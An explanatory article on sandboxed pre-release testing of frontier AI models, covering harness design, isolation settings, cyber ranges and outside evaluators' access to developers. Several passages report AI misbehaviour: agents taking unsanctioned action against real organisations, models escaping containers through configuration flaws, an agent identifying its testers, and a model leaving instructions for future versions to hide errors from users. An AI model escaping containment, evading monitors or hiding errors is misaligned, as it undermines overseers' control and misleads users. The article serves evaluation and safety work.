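# Sandboxed Testing of Frontier AI Systems Before Release, and the Expertise It Builds

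## What a pre-release testing sandbox is

A pre-release testing sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which evaluators let a new AI model act, to measure what it can do before its developer offers it to the public. Evaluators mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers test their own models, and since late 2023 government institutes, non-profits and security firms have tested them too, mostly by voluntary agreement. Officials call this "pre-deployment testing".

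The isolation became necessary when models began to act. A language model takes in text and produces text, and a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person does something with it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Each tool call is a short structured message that specifies an action, such as running a command or opening a page. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so a separate program, the harness, reads the message, has the action performed and returns the result as the model's next input. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, uses the related word "scaffold" for the structures around a model that let it use tools or break a task into parts.

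Evaluators have the harness send the model's commands to a sandbox so that a model being tested for hacking skill doesn't hack from an ordinary office computer. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) defines a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Most sandboxes consist of containers or virtual machines. A container is a walled-off set of programs with its own files and network settings, but it shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its operating system. It uses more resources but is generally harder to break out of, and AISI offers it for high-risk tests.

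In either case, the sandbox contains only the model's actions, while the model itself usually runs on the developer's servers. The isolation is also not guaranteed. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

"Sandbox" also has a legal meaning. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Financial regulators popularized the idea. A firm in such a scheme may serve real customers, whereas an agent in a technical sandbox should have no contact with real people or systems, and submitting it does not relax any rules for its developer. Evaluators who write "sandbox" alone mean the computing environment, while lawyers usually write "regulatory sandbox" for the legal arrangement.

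### One test from start to finish

The test below is invented, but its parts follow published practice. A developer plans to release a model in four weeks and gives an evaluation institute remote access to a near-final version in two forms. One has the refusals and filters that the public will meet. The other attempts whatever the user asks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI called the second form a "Helpful Only" version and asked developers to supply it, along with the means to switch safeguards on and off. Testing without safeguards matters because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. The institute also wants to know what the model could do for a criminal who got around them.

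The institute wrote its test before the model arrived. AISI's staff also document, review and approve their experiments and draft the form of the report in advance, because time is short once access begins. The test is a small cyber range, a simulated company network with a web server, a file server, a staff laptop and a payroll database. The agent starts on a separate machine with common hacking tools but no passwords, and it must find a secret string in the database. Security specialists call the string a flag and the exercise "capture the flag". The institute allows ten runs, each with a budget of 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI found in 2026 that raising such caps changes measured capability.

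The staff spend two days on elicitation before the scored runs, trying to bring out the most that the model can do. They try different instructions, give the model a file for notes and adjust its settings. They do this on practice networks, because tuning on the real test would inflate the score. It is uncertain how much of the model's ability elicitation brings out. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. A low score may therefore be due to the evaluators' limits as much as the model's.

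Then the harness sends the model its task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to scan the network. The harness runs the scan inside the sandbox and sends back the output, which lists four machines. The model inspects the web server more closely, finds outdated software and tries a known attack. This loop continues for several hundred steps, until the agent submits a flag or the tokens run out. Each run starts in a fresh copy of the network so that nothing left over from one attempt can help the next. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for its harness, describes the same rule of one sandbox instance per test item.

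A scorer, in this case a few lines of code, compares each submitted string with the true flag. Five of the ten runs succeed. The scorer also records milestones, and the agent reaches the file server in three of the failed runs. AISI recommends this kind of partial credit because an evaluator needs to know how close a model is to a threshold as well as whether it has crossed it.

Before the number counts as a finding, people read the transcripts, the full records of the model's messages and tool calls. In two of the successful runs, the agent found the database password in a set-up script that the institute had forgotten to delete, so those runs are weak evidence of its skill at attack. In one failed run, the database had crashed at the start. Excluding these three runs leaves three successes in seven. Professional testers make similar errors. AISI's hardest range, a simulated research company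 called Zero Energy, had a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than its builders intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Finally, the institute reports to the developer. It compares the result with those of earlier models and human experts, and it states that the test was run with filters off, a fixed budget and no defenders watching the network. It may hold back some of its method, since a developer that knew all the tasks could train on them, even by accident. AISI has said that one way to protect a test is for the developer to guarantee that it will not log the test traffic. The developer can then strengthen its filters, restrict who gets the model's full cyber skills, delay the release or go ahead unchanged, since the report is not binding under a voluntary agreement.

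Actual tests can be far larger. In Zero Energy, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, consumed 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, Help Net Security reported. Much pre-release testing needs no sandbox. AISI also gives models sets of written questions, has specialists probe them in conversation, and runs studies that compare people helped by a model with people who have only internet search. In 2024 it sorted this work into tiers by effort, which it described as an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. The deepest assessments, with full teams of experts, take several weeks. A worrying early result therefore calls for more time just as the release date approaches.

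### Why anyone tests before release

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued for outside testing in November 2023, when the British government announced its agreement with AI companies. He said in a government press release that until then only the companies that built new models had tested them, and that the public should not rely on those companies to "mark their own homework". AISI later added that outsiders may find weaknesses a developer missed, that governments get early notice of what is coming, and that a state body can use security information no company holds. AISI also acknowledged that developers know their own models best when it asked for regular technical discussions with their staff and the results of their internal tests.

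Testing after release could bring all of those benefits, but testing before release can also prevent harm that cannot be undone. Until release, the developer controls who uses the model and can still change the product. Afterwards it can tighten a filter or close an account, but it cannot take back instructions that someone has already read or reverse a break-in that an agent has already helped to commit. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, loses almost all control at release. If a test reveals a danger a month later, the developer can warn defenders but cannot change or recall the copies. The case for early testing is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and weaker but still real for models that a company serves from its own computers.

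Release is also a less natural dividing line than the term "pre-release testing" suggests. A model can become more capable after release, when its developer connects it to new tools or outsiders write better scaffolds, and AISI has listed both as reasons to test again. Risk can also begin before release. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the November 2026 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI directors de Zoete and Burnikell, warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and that some of those models may never reach the market. A test in the last weeks before launch comes too late to prevent problems during those months.

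### The parties and their origins

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models, run the largest share of the tests and decide when to release. AISI is a research body that now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

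Its American counterpart sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Most writing on the subject predates the last change and calls it CAISI.

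METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Apollo Research looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models, and was an early partner of the British effort (Buckley, 2024, *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*). Irregular, a private security company, works on cyber tests as a contractor and joined AISI in a study of how large a token budget such tests need. AISI has also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research to adopt its sandboxing software.

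On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the British government turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's job as testing new frontier models, including open-source ones, before and after release. Nine companies had agreed to such tests at the summit, according to the *Third progress report* by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024). By the time that report was published on 5 February 2024, the institute had 23 new technical researchers and had begun pre-release testing, though Hogarth did not name the models.

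AISI wrote its own harness for this work, called Inspect, and made it open source. Its post on the open-sourcing is dated 21 April 2024, and the government announced the release on 10 May in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). Inspect is a software library for giving tasks to a model and scoring the results. Because the licence is open, a company, a university or another government can write tests in the same form and rerun those that others publish. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint pre-release tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025 and, by its own account, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of that year.

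### Three questions for the evidence

A score from a simulated network, with the filters off and nobody defending, is useful only if a developer or government learns something true from it in time and acts differently as a result. AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

Inspect is public, so it will remain available even if any one agreement ends. The judgement needed to design a range or spot a forgotten password in a transcript may not last, because the people who have it can leave, and they can practise it on unreleased models only while developers give them access.

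Test set-ups can fall behind the models. The Turkish news site TRT Haber reported in December 2026 that AISI had planned to use one set-up, Zero Energy, for several months, but OpenAI's newest models got through it the first time AISI tested them.

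## How the test environments are built

In August 2025, AISI published the layout of its agent tests with the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of plugins for its harness, Inspect. AISI had found existing sandboxes too limited. Some could run a model's Python code safely but blocked the agent from using the internet or files, which ruled out most tests of hacking or office work. But looser limits are risky because evaluators cannot easily predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be or whether it will pursue its own aims.

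### What runs inside the sandbox and what stays outside

The model stays on its developer's servers, and Inspect runs on a computer the evaluators control. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which may be on that computer or elsewhere.

In its manual, AISI illustrates the division with a tool that lists the files in a folder. The model calls the tool with the name of a folder. Inspect runs the tool's code, a short Python function, outside the sandbox. The function sends the Linux command for listing files to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. Inspect then passes the output to the model. Only the commands that a tool sends to the sandbox run there, although people often say that "tool calls run in the sandbox".

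Inspect also separates errors the model can respond to from faults in the test infrastructure. If a command takes too long or lacks permission to open a file, the model can receive the error message and try something else. If the connection to the sandbox breaks, Inspect records an error for that test item and does not report it to the model. Otherwise, a network fault at the institute could be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

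Inspect keeps the scoring code and the record of the run outside the sandbox, so they survive even if an agent deletes every file inside it. Inspect also sends commands into the sandbox from outside, but a script that the agent has written can start further programs, which Inspect does not approve individually. AISI's argument that the arrangement is secure because Inspect starts and allows everything inside the sandbox therefore holds only for the commands Inspect sends itself. The separation also lets evaluators change the environment without rewriting the harness. With the add-on package *Inspect Sandboxes*, for example, each test item runs on a cloud company's machines while Inspect runs on the evaluator's own.

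AISI acknowledged that a sandboxed agent might use an injection attack, in which a program mistakes hostile data for instructions, to reach Inspect's Python code. The sandbox has to send its output back to Inspect, so the two can never be completely separate. In August 2025 AISI treated this as a future risk and said it was considering countermeasures, but did not describe any.

Some tools run outside the sandbox. In the November 2026 version of the manual, AISI warns that cutting off the sandbox's network does not cut off Inspect's. A custom tool that fetches a web page from its own code will still reach the internet, and so will Inspect's web search tool. Some developers also run search or code-execution tools on their own servers, where the evaluators' network rules don't apply. METR covers this case in the December 2026 version of *Isolation Levels*, a guide to Hawk, the platform on which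 it runs Inspect tests. The guide reflects practice after that summer's incidents. METR advises evaluators to treat such a tool as internet access and to leave it off in high-risk tests. Hawk's operators can also have a gateway refuse the requests. The refusal names the forbidden tool but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under test may read the message.

### Tooling, host and network

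AISI released a sandboxing protocol with the toolkit to help evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model gets and whether it may execute code. The host axis covers the computer that runs the sandbox, and how well the set-up prevents a model from escaping into that computer or damaging it. The network axis covers the other systems the model can reach, including the internet.

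A strong setting on one axis does little to make up for a weak one on another. For example, an agent in a virtual machine with an open internet connection can attack a stranger's server without escaping the virtual machine. At AISI, the technical lead and the senior person responsible therefore choose the combination of settings for each test.

The toolkit's three plugins differ mainly on the host axis. The Docker Compose plugin runs one or more containers, usually on a single computer, and AISI recommends it for getting started. It is cheap and needs little preparation. Its drawback is that the containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and an agent that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. AISI warns in the manual that a capable model may obtain full rights within its container, so giving the agent an account with few privileges is not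 a dependable remedy.

Kubernetes is software that manages containers across many machines. AISI's plugin for it can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as demand changes, but it requires a cluster of machines and people who can run it. According to *inspect k8s sandbox*, the plugin's public description, AISI designed the plugin around its own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it.

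Kubernetes adds capacity, but an ordinary container in a cluster still shares a kernel with the other containers on the same machine. Catalyst Cloud's *Security*, a guide from a New Zealand hosting company, describes two barriers that operators can add. gVisor intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles them with an imitation kernel, while Kata Containers puts the container in a small virtual machine. Neither suits every job. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* notes that gVisor does not protect against all flaws in Nvidia's graphics drivers, which is a problem for any test in which the agent trains or runs models of its own.

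The Proxmox plugin supplies the virtual machines that AISI offers for high-risk tests. These machines need extra computing power, and they also need separate preparation because Inspect cannot build them from the standard files that define containers.

Stronger isolation can also distort test results. METR reports that in its most closely monitored virtual machines, where the system records each program before letting it start, a simple script started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 without the recording. Some older programs do not run there at all. An agent might fail a task for reasons like these rather than lack of skill. METR tells its users to do a small trial run first.

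### Settings for three tests

Suppose that an institute has three tests to run on one unreleased model. The settings in the table are illustrations, not AISI's own ratings.

| Test | Tooling | Host | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written questions about virology | None | No sandbox | Only Inspect's connection to the model |
| Repairing a faulty program | Command line and text editor | Container with limits on memory and processor use | None, with software libraries installed beforehand |
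| Cyber range | Command line and attack tools | Virtual machines on a dedicated server | Connections within the range and no route out |

The first test does not need a sandbox, because the model only writes answers and there is nothing to run. It would need one if the questions asked for short programs and the scorer ran them. Testers do need to check that the developer's web search is off, because it would let the model look up answers and might carry the institute's confidential questions to outside sites.

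To repair a program, the agent has to run it, perhaps dozens of times, and a faulty program can fill the memory or overwrite files. A container with fixed limits handles such accidents, but a model with strong hacking skills needs a virtual machine even for this task. The agent has no internet access because it might find the published repair online and does not need the internet once the libraries are installed. If it did have to download something, the institute could allow access to a few named sites. METR gives the example of a list with only the two addresses of the Python package index, which the sandbox can reach only through the standard web ports.

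The network setting is easy to get wrong. When evaluators supply no configuration file for Docker, Inspect generates one that closes the network. When they write their own, perhaps only to raise a memory limit, their file replaces Inspect's, and Docker allows outgoing internet traffic by default. As AISI points out in the manual, they have to add the line that closes the network themselves. Shared folders are also risky, because an agent that can write to a folder on the host could edit the configuration file and give later runs more privileges than the evaluators intended. The version of Inspect that the November 2026 manual covers blocks such folders unless someone overrides the block.

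In the cyber range, the agent's task is to break into machines, so the institute should assume that it will also try to escape the test environment. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a dedicated server limits what an escaped agent would find. An internal network connects the machines so that the agent can attack them, and it blocks all other traffic. If the agent scans the wrong addresses, it gets no response and doesn't reach anyone's real server.

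### How a cyber range is made

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explained that AISI's cyber team started with capture-the-flag exercises because a few lines of code can grade them and access to an unreleased model is often short. Exercises from public competitions also come with a record of how human players did, but the solutions are online, so a model may have seen them in training. AISI commissioned its own exercises before adapting any public ones.

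Ghanem found these exercises too simple to represent the attacks that worried his team. A typical one consists of a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another, so the agent can find all of them with a quick scan. Few exercises include false trails or monitoring software that might catch an intruder. The agent succeeds by finding a string, whether or not it could have smuggled the data out.

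The simplest ranges were pairs of machines, one to attack from and one to attack. *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, Meta's instructions for a 2024 test, asked users to supply these pairs and use each only once, so that every run began with machines in a known state. Inspect users can set up the same arrangement with two named containers, one for the agent and one for the victim, and a line that copies the flag to the victim. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* (2025) is an extension to Inspect that AISI says is meant to streamline the creation of agentic cyber tests.

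A company network needs more, because its machines run different operating systems, including Windows, and firewalls divide it into sections. Ghanem said that the AISI team decided against staying with Kubernetes and adding software that imitates firewalls between containers, because it would still have been hard to host anything other than Linux or to reproduce realistic monitoring. Instead, the team built the network on physical servers with a hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines. The designers can then arrange the connections as they like and install off-the-shelf software with its security holes unpatched, which they could not responsibly do on a live network.

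Designers then plant weaknesses and the clues that link them. A document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network works, and the agent must remember this much later. Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining stock weaknesses, but Ghanem doubted that they could link them in this way. He also found that ranges for training human staff often point the player towards a single weakness, whereas a real intruder has to explore and back out of dead ends.

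The designers must also decide where the attack begins. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges gave the agent a foothold in the network from the start, since attackers have many ways to get one and the team wanted to see what the agent would do next. The ranges had no simulated employees for the agent to trick, so the results don't measure its ability at phishing, a common way into real companies.

AISI describes two finished ranges in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The security company SpecterOps designed and built both, according to an acknowledgement from AISI on the company's page *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

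The steps make partial scoring possible. For "The Last Ones", AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes against the tokens it has used, so a run that stalls still contributes to the result. One step may be a routine scan and the next a problem that takes a specialist hours, so an agent that has completed 16 of the 32 steps has not necessarily done half the work. A numbered sequence also reflects the route the designers expected. Irregular's test, *CyScenarioBench*, uses attack trees, which are diagrams that show what must be true before each step can work and which steps depend on others. They suit attacks with more than one route.

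Ghanem described two further kinds of scoring. Automatic graders can read the logs of hundreds of runs and summarise where agents get stuck. The range can also check for an effect instead of a string, for instance by imitating an industrial machine's controller and testing whether the agent changed how the controller behaves.

Stotles' procurement listing *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* describes an AISI order for ranges that imitate company networks. The supplier had to deliver a set of tasks, a working solution to each task, an automated grader and an environment that works with Inspect. The solutions matter because failing an impossible task shows nothing about an agent's ability. AISI also told the supplier not to try the tasks on any model whose operator logs the traffic.

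Ghanem thought few good ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. He thought this was probably the right use of their time. An institute that wants a new range has to compete for those people or hire a company such as SpecterOps.

### Realism against isolation

Much of the realism that Ghanem wanted takes extra work but doesn't make the tests less safe. Evaluators can put Windows machines, false trails and monitoring software inside a sealed network. They can also add defenders, as RAND, the American research organisation, recommended in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Realism conflicts with safety when it requires things that evaluators cannot copy into the range, chiefly the live internet and the people on it.

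Real intruders use the internet throughout an attack to look up newly published flaws, download tools and send stolen data to servers they have rented. In a sealed range, the agent has only what it learned in training and what the evaluators installed, so a failure there may understate what the same model could do for a criminal with internet access. A success is stronger evidence of what the model could do, because the agent had no such help, though the absence of defenders may still have made the attack easier.

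An open internet connection lets the agent work more as an attacker would, but it puts people who never agreed to take part at risk. An agent can mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise, or decide that attacking it is a useful step towards the flag. Open access can also make the measurement less accurate, because the agent may find a published solution to the exercise without using the hacking skills the evaluators wanted to test.

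Evaluators can compromise by allowing access only to named sites or by copying useful sites into the sealed network. A copy is safer but goes out of date, and someone has to guess which pages the agent will need. A list of permitted sites keeps the information current, but an agent can misuse a permitted site. METR points out more generally that isolation doesn't limit what an agent does in the places it can reach. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person also review the agent's tool calls as they happen and be able to end the run. This is demanding because a single run in AISI's Zero Energy range can last 15 hours.

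An agent in a sealed network can still learn about the people testing it. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and taken measures to hide the agent's location. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this may also work out that it is being tested.

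For tests of dangerous skills, the case for sealing the network is stronger than the case for leaving it open. On an open network, the system could break into a company that had nothing to do with the test, and evaluators could not undo that. A sealed test may produce too low a score, but evaluators can state that limitation in their report and try to estimate its size.

### Designs on paper and in use

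In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure. One of its five layers, "Isolate", is meant to match containment to the risk of the work. This rule is sensible but hard to apply before a release, because the risk depends on what the model can do, which the institute is running the test to find out. It has to choose the sandbox based on earlier models, so the sandbox could be too weak if the new model is much more capable.

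Published designs show what their builders were guarding against. In August 2025, AISI wrote that its main concern was agents that damage infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests of deliberate escape and still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes on their own initiative. An outside engineer can check such a document for omissions but cannot tell from it whether a particular installation follows the design. Even METR tells its users to check the isolation of some cloud providers before relying on it, because Hawk's usual guarantees do not apply to those providers.

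*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes an experiment AISI ran in March 2026 to test whether sandboxes hold against capable models. AISI placed containers inside hardened virtual machines and asked models to break out of the containers. The models often succeeded where the container had a common configuration mistake, and during development one model found an escape route that the designers had not intended. No model solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a flaw that was already public, so careful configuration and timely updates would have stopped many of them. Anthropic has written that, in its commercial products, its engineers have put the most effort into containment, and that many of their most surprising security failures have also involved containment.

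AISI's own platform had such a flaw. In July 2026, before the wider security changes it made after that summer's incidents, AISI reported that it had used several frontier models to search the platform for configuration mistakes. One model, using less than £150 worth of tokens, found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

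## What access outside evaluators are given

Outside evaluators build their own sandboxes, but the developer decides which version of a model they may test and what else they may see. A team that can only send prompts can report how the model behaved during the test. The team needs records that only the developer has to find out how the model came to behave that way or what it does inside the company.

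### Access to the model and its records

The most limited form of access is to a near-final model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Evaluators use the model much as customers will. If it helps with a dangerous request, they have shown that its safeguards can fail, but they learn little from a refusal about what the model is able to do. The developer may also keep training the model after the test, so the released version could behave differently.

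Testing a model without its safeguards helps evaluators tell whether it refuses a task or is unable to do it. If the unprotected model completes an attack that the protected one refuses, the evaluators know that the public's safety depends on the safeguards. If the unprotected model also fails, and elicitation was thorough, it probably lacks the skill. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently reduced or removed safeguards for this work.

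A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often keep the full trace from customers, but OpenAI let METR read it for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with the trace may discover that a model failed a task on purpose or recognised that it was being tested. But the trace is not a complete record of the model's computation, so an innocent-looking trace doesn't rule out that the model failed on purpose.

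Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves at intervals during training. Evaluators can question a series of them to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared, and can look for its cause if they also have the training data and rewards. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. He argued that when a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, only this kind of access can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model could easily have missed this.

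Developers have also given outsiders access that was not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company supplied its most capable internal model, raw reasoning traces and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of the unpublished information METR could disclose. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, which would cover some of the months when companies use their strongest models only in-house.

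Some reviewers assess a company's argument instead of testing its model, which can show that the company has not made its case but not whether the model is dangerous. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR read the unredacted text and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) found in May that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

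### Testing without revealing secrets

Evaluators want to keep their questions out of training data, and developers want to keep their training methods and model parameters from rivals. Evaluators mostly rely on contracts and internal rules to protect what they learn. METR (2026), for instance, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. But developers have reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

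Technical methods can reduce how much each side has to trust the other. Edwards reported that in March 2026 CAISI teamed up with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One general method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, both in encrypted form. Both sides inspect the test program beforehand, and the hardware then issues a signed statement that only this program is running. Only the output they agreed on, such as a score, leaves the enclave.

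Another method leaves the data with the developer. The evaluator writes an analysis, the developer approves it and runs it on its own machines, and the evaluator receives only the answer. For example, an evaluator could learn how many training documents contain a certain test question without reading any of them. The evaluator still needs some assurance that the developer ran the analysis on the real training set.

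These methods suit written questions with fixed answers better than long agent tests. If an enclave had released only the score in the invented cyber test, the staff would have missed the forgotten password that spoiled two of the successes. Releasing the transcripts would solve that problem but reveal more of the model's behaviour to the evaluator. CAISI and OpenMined set out to develop methods like these, but their partnership is not yet evidence that such methods work for agents.

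### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the developing company for a period and can see internal systems and talk to staff. Reviewers brought in only shortly before launch, as was usual until recently, arrive too late to see a behaviour develop in training.

The first placements were short. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI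 received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose any redactions on their own.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

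Anthropic began an "embedded evaluator" partnership that month with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's" and admitting that the details were "still being worked out".

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public without revealing the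 content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks, although METR is there by invitation rather than under legal authority.

Anthropic has therefore carried out most of its commitment for one evaluator. It is building three tiers of access, and in October METR was the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The October terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported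 that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR's best-known work at Anthropic, a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, came out on 5 November. It doesn't count towards the commitment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the study had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

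### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation gets a different selection. The table combines the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quoted from OpenAI and Apollo with the payment details in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

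| Evaluator | Subject | Main access | Duration and pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; paid |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Unpaid |
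| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks; unpaid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, examined with Goodfire's own platform | Paid |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and decides which experiments to do. OpenAI and METR also planned a broader study of the company's monitoring but had not agreed on its scope. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

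Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will investigate four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. It may examine only the models and periods agreed for those claims. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

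Apollo's researchers may speak with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and they may suggest people to authorise. If anyone else brings them confidential information about the research, they must end the conversation and go through OpenAI. They cannot publish something they learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

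Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge its findings. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The Forum's five conditions

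Two months earlier, on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier companies. OpenAI's pilot meets some of the letter's five conditions much more fully than others.

The signatories' first condition was that evaluators be independent. A frontier company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on their findings. Ordinary fees are allowed, so neither Apollo's pay nor the computing credits that METR and Transluce may accept breach the condition. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve the models. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion,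 which Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it resembles a contractor's work more than an audit.

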